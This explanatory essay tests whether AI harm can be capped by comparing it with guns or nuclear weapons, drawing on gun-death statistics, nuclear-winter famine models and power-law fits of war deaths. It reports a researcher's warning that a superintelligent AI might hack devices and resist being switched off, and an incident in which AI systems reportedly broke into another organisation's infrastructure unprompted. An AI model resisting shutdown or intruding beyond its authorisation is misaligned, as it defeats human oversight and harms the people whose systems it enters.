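# Can the worst harm from a superhuman AI be bounded by comparing it with weapons?

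## The claim that AI can do no worse than a weapon

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is very dangerous often ask, "What is the worst it can do?" They tend to answer by naming a weapon. Some say that an AI in the wrong hands is like a gun. Others grant that it might be like a nuclear weapon, and point out that humanity has lived with those since 1945. Both answers set an upper limit on the harm. They are attractive because they replace a speculative question about machines that may not exist yet with a historical one about familiar weapons.

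People seldom spell the argument out. Written as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. AI is a tool, so it does only what people do with it.
2. People already know the tools of destruction and the harm that each can do.
3. The worst of those tools does an amount of harm, H.
4. Therefore AI does at most H.

The first three lines support the conclusion only if we add the premise that no new tool can do more harm than the worst existing one. That premise has been false at least once. Yossi Mekelberg, a scholar of international relations writing in Arab News, recalls the 1939 letter that Leo Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed, which warned President Franklin D. Roosevelt that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs". Anyone who made the argument that year would have set H at the damage that chemical explosives do, and the atomic bombs of August 1945 would have proved them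 wrong. Whether AI is another such case remains open, but a defender of the argument needs to give some reason for thinking that AI in particular can't do more harm than H.

### The gun form and the nuclear form

The argument comes in two forms, which set H at very different levels. In the gun form, harm depends on the user and stays local, because a gun does nothing until someone fires it, and then it hits people within range. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1.

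A more general version of the same thought is Mekelberg's view that technology is neutral, and that the people who invent, introduce and regulate it determine whether it does good or harm. That may be right about responsibility, but it gives no figure for H, since a hydrogen bomb and a kitchen knife are equally neutral in this sense and differ enormously in the harm they can do. Mekelberg still takes the danger seriously. He wants AI to arrive at a pace that lets societies discuss it, and he worries that it "could also bypass human judgment altogether", in which case premise 1 would fail.

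People who say AI can do no worse than nuclear weapons concede that the harm could be vast, but they argue that humanity would survive it and that governments have managed the nuclear danger for eighty years. In July 2023, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, likened language models such as ChatGPT to cars and nuclear weapons, both of which had frightened the public before rules made them tolerable (Fortune, 2023). He credited the treaties and inspections that restrict the spread of nuclear weapons with preventing the all-out war that his generation feared.

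Survival and good management are separate claims. The first concerns the size of the harm, and the second concerns how likely the worst outcome is. Deterrence has kept warheads in their silos, but it hasn't reduced the damage they would do if launched. Someone who starts by comparing AI with a gun, and then hears about engineered pandemics, can also easily switch to the bomb without noticing that H has grown by several orders of magnitude.

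People also use the same comparison to raise alarm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers of AI, signed it. So did Gates, about six weeks before he published his reassuring version. The statement doesn't limit how bad the harm could be either, since one can rank a danger beside nuclear war while believing it to be larger or smaller. Whether the comparison alarms or reassures seems to depend on whether the speaker has in mind the destructive power of nuclear weapons or the fact that humanity has survived them so far.

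### Terms, units and scope

A *superhuman general AI* is a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and research. The term does not imply that such a system exists today. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a slightly stricter definition of "artificial superintelligence" in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. He defines it as an AI better than the best human at every mental task. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a much weaker claim when he told Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". A system can be superhuman at some tasks, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, without being superhuman at nearly all of them.

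An *upper limit* is a level of harm that nothing the AI does could exceed. People often mistake the *worst on record*, which is the largest harm of a given kind that has happened, or the worst harm that people think likely, for an upper limit. The weapon argument gives a *limit by analogy*, which is an upper limit on the harm from one thing, inferred from the harm done by another thing that it is said to resemble.

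Axios quotes Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic about the dangers of superhuman AI, as calling an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He may well be correct, but he is comparing probabilities, and the worst AI catastrophe could be less likely than a nuclear war and still do more harm.

Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe, which match a distinction that most specialists draw. *Misuse* is people using an AI to cause harm. *Loss of control* is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that act against their interests. Gates separates the two in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), where he asks whether AIs will be "under control of bad people or out of human control". The gun form of the claim covers only misuse, because a gun has no counterpart to loss of control. For misuse,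 the quantity to watch is *uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI beyond what other tools already provide.

An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In public debate, people usually say "doom" instead. Axios notes that some of them mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether to call it doom.

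A claim about the limits of harm needs a unit for measuring harm. Deaths, the most obvious unit, leave out a lot. A cyberattack that shut down an economy might kill few people but do enormous financial damage. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, they might all survive but no longer run the world. The death count would then be zero, and the harm would show up only in a measure of permanence, meaning whether humanity can ever recover.

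Because extinction is permanent, it is also worse than its death toll alone would make it. The world has a little over eight billion people. An event that killed one billion of them would cause about an eighth as many deaths as extinction, but it would be less than an eighth as bad because the seven billion survivors could rebuild and have children.

The claim also needs a scope, such as one event, one year, or all time. One nuclear bomb is far worse than one shooting, but guns have killed more people since 1945, because people shoot one another every day and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Scope matters most for harms with a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total. For these harms, a decade without a very large event is poor evidence of how much harm a century will bring.

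The phrase "no worse than a gun" also mistakenly compares a whole technology with a single object. A fair comparison would be between AI and all the guns in the world, or between a single AI system and a single gun. A testable version of the claim might be that no single event caused by a superhuman general AI can kill more than ten million people. "AI is no worse than a gun" leaves unclear what would count as evidence against it.

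### What Coxon, Gates and Trump said in autumn 2026

The comparison with weapons came back into the news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Since building nuclear weapons is also a human activity, his claim implies that it is less dangerous.

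Coxon made the comparison explicit to Fox News, saying that people know how to control nuclear weapons but do not yet know how to control AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026). He does not estimate how much damage either would do. He disputes premise 1. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he responds to the common argument that someone could simply turn the system off. He argues that a system far more intelligent than humans might be able to hack any device, push biological research well past what scientists can do, and direct every robot at once, and that it could take aggressive steps to stay on if it preferred to.

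Most of this is conjecture about a system that does not exist. Coxon's one piece of hard evidence is a recent incident in which AI systems at OpenAI broke into another organisation's infrastructure without being told to. That counts against premise 1, but it is much weaker evidence about H, because what the systems did falls far short of what Coxon fears. Coxon himself said that current AI poses no imminent threat to humanity, CBS News reports in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and gave a probability of extinction, but he too called the risk from present models low.

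Gates keeps premise 1 and rejects the reassurance. He sees AI as dangerous chiefly as a tool in human hands, and he told *Meet the Press*, the NBC interview programme, that there has "never been a weapon as powerful" as ill-intentioned people with the latest AI. Two days later, on 29 September, he spoke with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Klein put to him the view, which Klein described as the governing one in Washington, that product liability and the companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. Gates could hardly believe the question. He answered that AI was the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near, and *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) records his next line: "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing."

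That sentence doesn't specify a unit or scope, and Gates said it while arguing for regulation. His other remarks are more definite. He told Klein that AI can already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions. On NBC, according to The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*, he was asked whether AI is "powerful enough to end all of humanity". He said that it could drive events that cause a billion deaths, and added that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, quotes both parts of the answer but overstates it in the opening, which says that Gates can see a future in which AI wipes out humanity.

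Gates offered these figures as judgments, and neither Osmonbekov nor Scribner records a calculation behind them. He says that designing a pathogen "worse than smallpox" once took the resources of a state, but small groups can now do it with AI. This is a claim about uplift, the help AI gives people who want to cause harm, and it suggests that the nuclear form of the argument picks the wrong weapon. If a designed disease can kill more people than a nuclear war, premise 3 should have named the disease, and H is higher. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that AI can do no worse than the worst known weapon. "Pretty hard" doesn't set an upper limit either, because it describes how difficult it would be to cause extinction, and Gates was talking about people using today's tools.

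President Donald Trump rejected the warnings outright. On 14 September he wrote on his Truth Social network that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'* reports. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He did not compare AI with a weapon in either post. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, later told reporters the president had meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". On that reading, Trump was predicting only that AI would not kill everyone within ten years, which would not rule out many deaths in that time or worse harm afterwards.

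Trump's proposed remedy is closer to the gun version of the comparison. By late September he had announced an "AI Force" to look for wrongdoing, which he said the existing criminal and civil justice system could handle "very easily", according to Hindustan Times' *Bill Gates' big AI warning*. Courts punish people and companies, so relying on them makes sense if a person the police can find is always involved in causing the harm, and if enough of society survives the first offence for the courts to keep working.

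Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a milder line. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he admired Coxon's courage, questioned his claims about the future and condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. He has a point about confident predictions, but a confident upper limit on the harm AI could do is also a prediction and needs just as much support.

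Judging the claim starts with the worst harm that guns and nuclear weapons have done and the worst they could do. The next questions are what evidence would establish an upper limit on anything, and whether the things that limit a weapon's harm would also limit an AI's. Then come the ways an AI could cause harm, starting with the known means of killing, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined for the case of extinction, and continuing with harms that no weapon does. Some limits would bind even a superhuman AI, and the behaviour of current systems offers a little evidence about how much harm an AI could do within them. If none of this establishes an upper limit, people still have to decide what to do without one.

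## How much harm guns and nuclear weapons do at their worst

Anyone who says that AI can do no worse than a gun needs a figure for guns, and that figure depends on what we count. A lone shooter has killed a few dozen people in one attack, while all the world's guns kill about a quarter of a million people a year. Only two nuclear weapons have hit cities, so almost all estimates of the worst they can do come from computer models of hypothetical wars.

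### Guns, from one attack to the whole world

The deadliest attack by a single shooter was probably the one on the Norwegian island of Utøya in July 2011, which killed 69 people. A shooting in Australia in 1996 killed 35 and led the government to buy back guns and license every owner, according to Think Global Health's *A roadmap to effective gun violence policy*.

The figure is much larger for a whole country over a year. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, reports 44,447 gun deaths in the United States in 2024, down from 46,728 in 2023. Of the 2024 deaths, 62% were suicides and 35% were homicides.

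The usual source for worldwide gun deaths is the Global Burden of Disease, a research project based at the University of Washington that estimates deaths by cause in almost every country. Its paper *Global Mortality From Firearms, 1990-2016* estimates that guns killed 251,000 people in 2016, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 195,000 to 276,000. About 161,000 were homicides, 67,500 were suicides and 23,000 were accidents. The estimate for 1990 was 209,000.

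Later data give a similar total. *Global burden and trends of firearm violence in 204 countries/territories* reports 2019 firearm death rates of 2.23 per 100,000 people for violence, 0.65 for self-harm and 0.26 for accidents. In a world of 7.7 billion people, that implies about 240,000 deaths, though the figure is rough because the rates are age-adjusted. Think Global Health gives 2.6 million deaths over the last decade, or 260,000 a year. A quarter of a million a year seems a safe round number.

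That number leaves out most people shot in wars. The Pew Research Center, which uses the 2023 edition of the same project, says the gun deaths cover physical violence, self-harm and accidents. The project counts war deaths separately. According to *Firearm violence*, about 10% of all firearm deaths occur in conflicts. If the 251,000 deaths in 2016 were the other 90%, wars would have added about 28,000 that year.

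An average like this is a poor guide to the worst wars. Armies and militias fought the war that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 largely with small arms. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that 5.4 million more people died there by 2007 than would have died in peacetime. Most of them died of disease and hunger, and only a small share were killed by bullets. Critics argue that the committee assumed too low a peacetime death rate, which would make its estimate too high.

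Whether to attribute those deaths to guns depends partly on how deaths are counted, but the same method should apply to nuclear weapons. Most of the deaths in the largest estimates for nuclear war are from starvation far from any explosion. If those count as deaths caused by nuclear weapons, then deaths from hunger and disease among people in the Congo driven from their homes by rifles and other arms should count as deaths caused by those arms.

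It is similarly unclear whether to count suicides. Leaving out suicides and accidents lowers the yearly total by about a third, from 251,000 deaths to 161,000 homicides, and the lower figure seems more relevant if the comparison is with an AI in hostile hands. But Think Global Health reports that a young person who attempts suicide is three to four times more likely to die if there is a gun in the home, so guns do cause some of these deaths.

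The choice of unit, such as a single attack or a decade of deaths, matters far more. A decade of gun deaths worldwide is about 38,000 times the 69 deaths at Utøya, and both can be called "the harm of guns". Someone who says that AI is no worse than a gun could mean that it will never kill more than 69 people at once, or that it will never kill more than a few million people in ten years, which would still be a terrible outcome.

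### What nuclear weapons have done so far

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Early American estimates were about 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. Later estimates, which were meant to include everyone who died by the end of that year, are about 140,000 and 70,000. Together, the two bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people. The range is wide because nobody knew exactly how many people were in the cities when the bombs fell, and because people kept dying from burns and radiation for months.

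Guns kill about as many people in an ordinary year as the two bombs of 1945 did, and probably more. But those bombs are a poor guide to what today's arsenals could do, so hardly anyone concludes that guns are more dangerous. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Some were retired and waiting for dismantlement. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and the United States and Russia owned about 83% of those. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles.

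These figures are also estimates. States publish less about their arsenals than they used to, and the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The total is still far below the 1980s peak of more than 70,000 warheads cited in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). The world now has thousands of nuclear weapons, but the worst harm on record comes from two bombs, used by one side against an enemy that had none to retaliate with.

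### From burning cities to famine

Direct deaths would be only part of the toll of a large nuclear war. Since the 1980s scientists have warned of a *nuclear winter*, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. The argument has five steps:

1. The heat of each explosion sets fire to buildings and vegetation, in some cases kilometres away. The blast wave then wrecks buildings and starts more fires. Where there is enough to burn and the air conditions are right, separate fires merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air upwards.
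2. The fires produce soot, and some of it rises with the hot air. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere, the layer above almost all weather, soot can stay for years, and because it is black, sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.
3. The soot spreads around the globe and absorbs sunlight that would have reached the ground. Land cools quickly and oceans more slowly, and rainfall declines in many places.
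4. Crops grow slowly in the cold and dim light, and in many regions they do not ripen before the season ends.
5. Stored food runs out, countries that normally export food keep it for themselves, and people starve, including in countries that took no part in the war.

Wildfires provide some evidence for the second step. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further and it lasted for many months. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the best-known recent model produces 250 times as much.

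The death tolls people now quote most often come from that model. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

The modellers used six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, which earlier studies had matched to wars of different sizes. They did not simulate the burning cities. They put each amount into the atmosphere of a climate model over one week in May, then fed the resulting temperature, sunlight and rainfall into a second model, which simulates the growth of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. A third model estimated the catch of wild sea fish. The modellers assumed that other crops would suffer the average loss of these four, and that livestock would decline in proportion to its feed. They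 then added up the calories each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food.

In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons in cities, each of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people, and the fires send up 5 million tonnes of soot. Farmland cools by as much as 1.5 °C, and the four crops yield 7% fewer calories on average over the first five years, a larger drop than any since worldwide records began in 1961.

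The largest simulated war between India and Pakistan uses 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each. It kills 164 million people directly and produces 47 million tonnes of soot, which cuts crop calories by up to half. At the end of the second year, 2.5 billion people have no food.

In the full-scale war scenario, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each produce 150 million tonnes of soot. At the worst point, farmland is almost 15 °C colder than normal, and three to four years after the war crops provide about 90% fewer calories. The explosions kill 360 million people. Another 5.3 billion, about fifteen times as many, are without food by the end of the second year, out of 6.7 billion in the countries the model covers.

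### What the famine totals assume

To reach the figure of 5.3 billion, the modellers assumed that each country would give 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to live on, to as many of its people as possible, and nothing to everyone else. They also assumed that people would eat half of the grain that now goes to animals, and that all international trade in food would stop.

Most of the famine in the smallest war scenario seems to come from governments closing their borders to food, and much less of it from soot. The world has about 13% more food calories in that scenario than it had in 2010, because people eat grain that animals would have eaten. Yet 255 million people are still without food, because they live in countries that do not grow enough and can no longer import it. In the modelling, stopping trade with no war at all would leave about 5% of the population, or roughly 350 million people,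 without food.

The death toll from the largest nuclear war considered between India and Pakistan would also depend heavily on how people share food. If people ate all the grain now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone to survive. The same failed harvests could therefore cause 2.5 billion deaths or, in principle, none. Equal sharing seems unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though farmers grew more than enough for everyone. But the figure of 2.5 billion assumes a complete and lasting halt to trade, which is also extreme, so the number of deaths would presumably fall somewhere in between.

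Good behaviour would help much less in the full-scale war. The world would lose about 77% of its food calories, and eating all the food that households now throw away would save only about 260 million of the 5.3 billion people who would otherwise starve.

The modellers left out several things that could lower the totals. Farmers might switch to cold-tolerant crops or build greenhouses, and people might produce food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or bacterial protein, though the modellers doubted that all this could happen in time to help in the second year. They also did not subtract the dead from the number of people who need food.

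The crop model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground through a damaged ozone layer, all of which could raise the totals. Even if the modellers were exactly right about the soot, the war they describe could kill more than 5.3 billion people.

### The dispute over how much soot would rise

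Critics of the nuclear winter models mostly dispute the first two steps, the fires and the rising smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts the famine totals with 2019 work by Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder consequences. If they are right, the famine model could be sound from the third step onwards and still greatly overestimate deaths, because it starts with too much soot.

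It is easy to see how experts could disagree so widely. In simplified form, the calculation is a product of five quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

Modest uncertainty about each of the five quantities makes the result very uncertain. If a modeller overestimates each one by a factor of two, the errors multiply to a factor of 32. The 150 million tonnes estimated for the full-scale war would then fall to less than 5 million, about the same as in the smallest scenario. All five errors are unlikely to point the same way, and they could just as well be underestimates.

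The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, finds serious gaps in the evidence on these effects. Researchers have poor data on how much flammable material modern cities contain. Large urban fires of the past may be a bad guide, since building materials and fire standards have changed. A blast wave can blow out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire, and researchers don't understand well how rubble burns. Another major unknown is how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain.

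The review does not settle who is right. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no death tolls for the wars it considered. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain and is greatest for the fires and their smoke, and for how people and governments would respond. It mainly recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided.

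Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that states would fire everything they had. The committee thought states were more likely to use about half. Its own large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the famine model's full-scale war. But 4,400 is about 45% of the usable stockpile that Kristensen and Korda estimate, which is roughly consistent with the committee's view. The famine model's choice of targets may be less plausible than its number of warheads. All 4,400 weapons hit urban targets, where there is most to burn, while the committee wants future scenarios to mix urban and non-urban targets.

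The Exchange Monitor reports that the committee, when it presented its work, asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That would help in estimating what a nuclear war would probably do, but it is less useful for finding an upper limit. Congress had also told the committee to leave out radioactive fallout, so the review does not cover all of the harm.

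Even if no soot reached the stratosphere, the explosions in the full-scale scenario would still kill 360 million people. That figure is open to doubt too, because it depends on the bombs hitting cities.

### The figures side by side

The table compares the worst harm on record with the worst harm modelled. All figures are numbers of deaths, except those for famine, which are numbers of people left without food.

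| What we count | Worst on record | Worst modelled |
|---|---|---|
| One attack by one shooter | 69 (Utøya, 2011) | No standard model |
| All guns worldwide for one year, without wars | About 250,000 (a typical recent year) | No standard model |
| One war fought largely with small arms | 5.4 million (Congo, 1998–2007; disputed, mostly disease and hunger) | No standard model |
| Nuclear weapons used on cities | 110,000–210,000 (Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945) | See the two rows below |
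| Regional nuclear war | Has never happened | 164 million directly, and 2.5 billion without food |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Has never happened | 360 million directly, and 5.3 billion without food |

People who say that AI can do "at most" what nuclear weapons do rarely specify which of these figures they mean, though the largest is at least 25,000 times the toll of 1945. The toll of 1945 is the worst on record, but it is not an upper limit, because the stockpiles could do far more harm. The figure of five billion deaths comes from a contested model whose scenarios were meant only as illustrations. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly, but he gives no figure for the most people it could kill.

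## What it takes to establish an upper limit

Someone who claims that AI can do at most H, the harm of the worst known weapon, can argue from the record, as a householder does in saying that the river has never reached the front door, or from a mechanism, such as the rim that stops a bath from filling any higher. Both arguments produce a figure, but only a mechanism explains why the harm can't exceed it.

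### Reading a limit off the record

The largest event on record is a better guide to the largest possible when events vary little in size. Adult height varies little. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the average, and measuring another billion people would be very unlikely to turn up anyone of 4 metres. The tallest height on record is therefore a decent guide to the tallest possible. Wars vary far more, since most kill thousands of people and a few have killed tens of millions.

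Statisticians often describe sizes like these with a *power law*, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is

(x/m)^(−a)

Here m is the smallest size the rule covers, and a sets how fast the chance falls as x grows. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 0.5, for example, an event 100 times larger is only 10 times less likely.

From this we can work out how bad the worst of n events will typically be. It should be about the size that one event in n exceeds, so we set the chance equal to 1/n and solve for x:

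typical record = m × n^(1/a)

With a = 0.5, the exponent 1/a is 2, so the record grows with the square of the number of events, even though the chance that any one event reaches a given size stays the same. If m is 1,000 deaths, the worst of 10 wars typically kills about 100,000 people, the worst of 20 about 400,000, and the worst of 100 about 10 million.

If someone takes the worst of the first 10 wars as an upper limit, there is an even chance that one of the next 10 will be worse. The same is true of heights, but a new record height would probably beat the old one by only a few centimetres. With a = 0.5, a war that breaks the record has an even chance of being at least four times as deadly as the previous worst.

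The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published the best-known modern fit for wars in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained it again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used a standard list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measured by battle deaths. A power law with a = 0.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well. (Clauset gives the exponent as 1.53 because his formula is for the chance of a war of size x, and the one above is for the chance of exceeding x.) These numbers give a typical record of about 12 million battle deaths, compared with 16.6 million in the actual worst war, the Second World War.

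Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war that large in any hundred years, if wars keep breaking out at the same rate and their sizes keep following the same power law. Under that law, a war with ten times as many battle deaths would be about 30% as likely. To show how strange power laws are, he imagines that the heights of Americans followed one with today's average. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

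Clauset was mainly interested in the "long peace" since 1945. Between 1940 and 2003, only five wars passed 26,625 battle deaths, his threshold for a large war. He simulated many histories in which the underlying danger never changed, and most of them contained a stretch at least as quiet. He calculated that the calm would have to last about another hundred years before it was good evidence that large wars had become less likely, though he can't rule out a modest decline in the risk. People who are reassured by eighty years of nuclear weapons without a nuclear war are relying on a shorter period than the total his calculation requires.

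Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back much further. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each had more than 3,000 victims, and they included civilians and the mass killings of some dictatorships. For conflicts above 25,000 victims, their fit implies that a is about 0.67, a slightly thinner tail than Clauset's. In both fits a is below 1, which means the power law has no finite average, so the average size of the wars in a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

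The average death toll of real wars must be finite, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths per war at the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. They then stretched the data with a logarithmic formula that leaves small death tolls almost unchanged and moves the cap to infinity. The formula turns 72 million deaths into about 72.4 million, 3.6 billion into about 5 billion, and 7.2 billion into infinity. They fitted a heavy tail to the stretched data, then converted the result back to get a finite average, which they call the *shadow mean*.

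The shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times as large as the plain average of the recorded wars, depending on which wars were included. For conflicts with at least 145,000 victims, after scaling to today's population, the shadow mean was about 37 million victims and the plain average was 18 million. The plain average is too low because the largest wars contribute a great deal to the true average but are so rare that none may have happened yet.

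Cirillo and Taleb based the shape of their curve on the historical record of conflicts, but set its upper limit at the total human population. The deadliest conflict in their data relative to world population, in third-century China, killed 19% of humanity, and they did not treat that share as a ceiling. Their limit is sound and would apply to an AI as much as to a war, but it isn't reassuring, because it allows for the death of everyone alive.

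### Why the fits can't be pushed very far

If the record can't supply an upper limit, a curve fitted to it can still be used to estimate how likely much larger wars are, but the estimate depends on the choice of curve. Stephen Clare, who writes about the risk of great-power war, once put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a much smaller figure. In a reply to the post, Clare accepted that his estimate had been too high and said he should have allowed for other distributions, some of which imply much lower chances of such a war. He also thought that the post had overcorrected, because its number was so tiny that something must have gone wrong.

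Two people can disagree this much because several heavy-tailed curves fit the known wars about equally well and diverge only for wars larger than any in the data. *How bad could a war get?* argues that more curve-fitting won't settle the matter and that we need a theory of what drives wars and what stops them growing. Perhaps very large wars become too complicated to supply and organise. Technology was probably a limit once, since armies with swords could not have killed everyone, but it may not be one now.

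The choice of unit matters here too. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports fitted exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars and about 2.5 for separate events within a war, such as battles and attacks. In the formula above, a is therefore 0.5 to 0.7 for wars and about 1.5 for single events. Doubling the number of events raises the typical record by about 60% when a = 1.5 and by 300% when a = 0.5. The claim that AI will never cause a disaster worse than the worst so far is therefore much bolder if "disaster" means a whole war than if it means a single attack.

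All these fits also assume that future wars will resemble past ones, so they can't allow for a new kind of weapon.

### How the method would have done in 1944

Suppose that in 1944 someone who knew nothing of the secret atomic projects had set an upper limit on the power of a bomb by looking at past bombs. The largest then in use were the Royal Air Force's 12,000-pound bombs, which exploded with the force of roughly 5 tons of TNT. A year later, the Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15,000 tons, some 3,000 times as much. Nobody could have predicted this from trends in bomb size, because all chemical explosives release broadly similar amounts of energy per kilogram, while nuclear fission releases millions of times more.

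Counting every man-made explosion, not just bombs, would have reduced the error to a factor of about five. In 1917 a ship full of munitions blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Canada, with the force of nearly 3,000 tons of TNT.

The atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful than earlier bombs, but the number of deaths in the worst single attack hardly changed. In the summer of 1943, British and American air raids on Hamburg killed around 40,000 people in about a week. On the night of 9 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo and started fires that killed about 100,000, though estimates vary. The Hiroshima bomb killed a similar number.

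A bomb can kill only the people within its reach. Roughly 300,000 people were in Hiroshima when it was bombed, so even a much stronger bomb could not have killed more than that in the city. This limit comes from how a bomb kills, and it worked well for a single bomb on a single city.

The atomic bomb did reduce the effort required. One aircraft with one bomb could now do what had taken a fleet, and governments could repeat the attack as often as they could build another bomb. A statistician who looked only at deaths per attack in 1945 could have concluded that the atomic bomb was no worse than a fire raid. That was about right for one attack, but it would have vastly underestimated the deaths in a war fought with the later arsenals, for which modelled death tolls run into the billions.

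Both sides of the argument about AI can use this case. Those who think the danger is overstated can say that a huge jump in power need not cause a similar jump in deaths, because other things limit deaths. Their opponents can reply that the limit lasted only while there were very few bombs, and that a superhuman general AI would be software, which is easier to copy than a bomb. Both arguments depend much more on a claim about what would limit the harm than on the past record.

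### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also had to consider a harm that had no precedent. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller worried the heat of a fission explosion might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, and they decided that it would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos National Laboratory report, LA-602.

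The argument compares energy gained with energy lost:

1. A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses.
2. Nearly all the gain would come from nitrogen nuclei fusing with one another. Nobody had measured how often they do this, so the physicists assumed that every collision between two of them causes a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of an especially energetic one.
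3. The main loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as light and X-rays. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes and can't help to keep the region hot.
4. Dividing the losses by the gains gives what the report calls the *safety factor*. As long as it is above 1, the fire dies out.

The safety factor gets smaller as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, the air would still lose 60% more energy than it gained, even with the gains deliberately exaggerated. The physicists wrote that their policy was to exaggerate the dangers wherever they were unsure.

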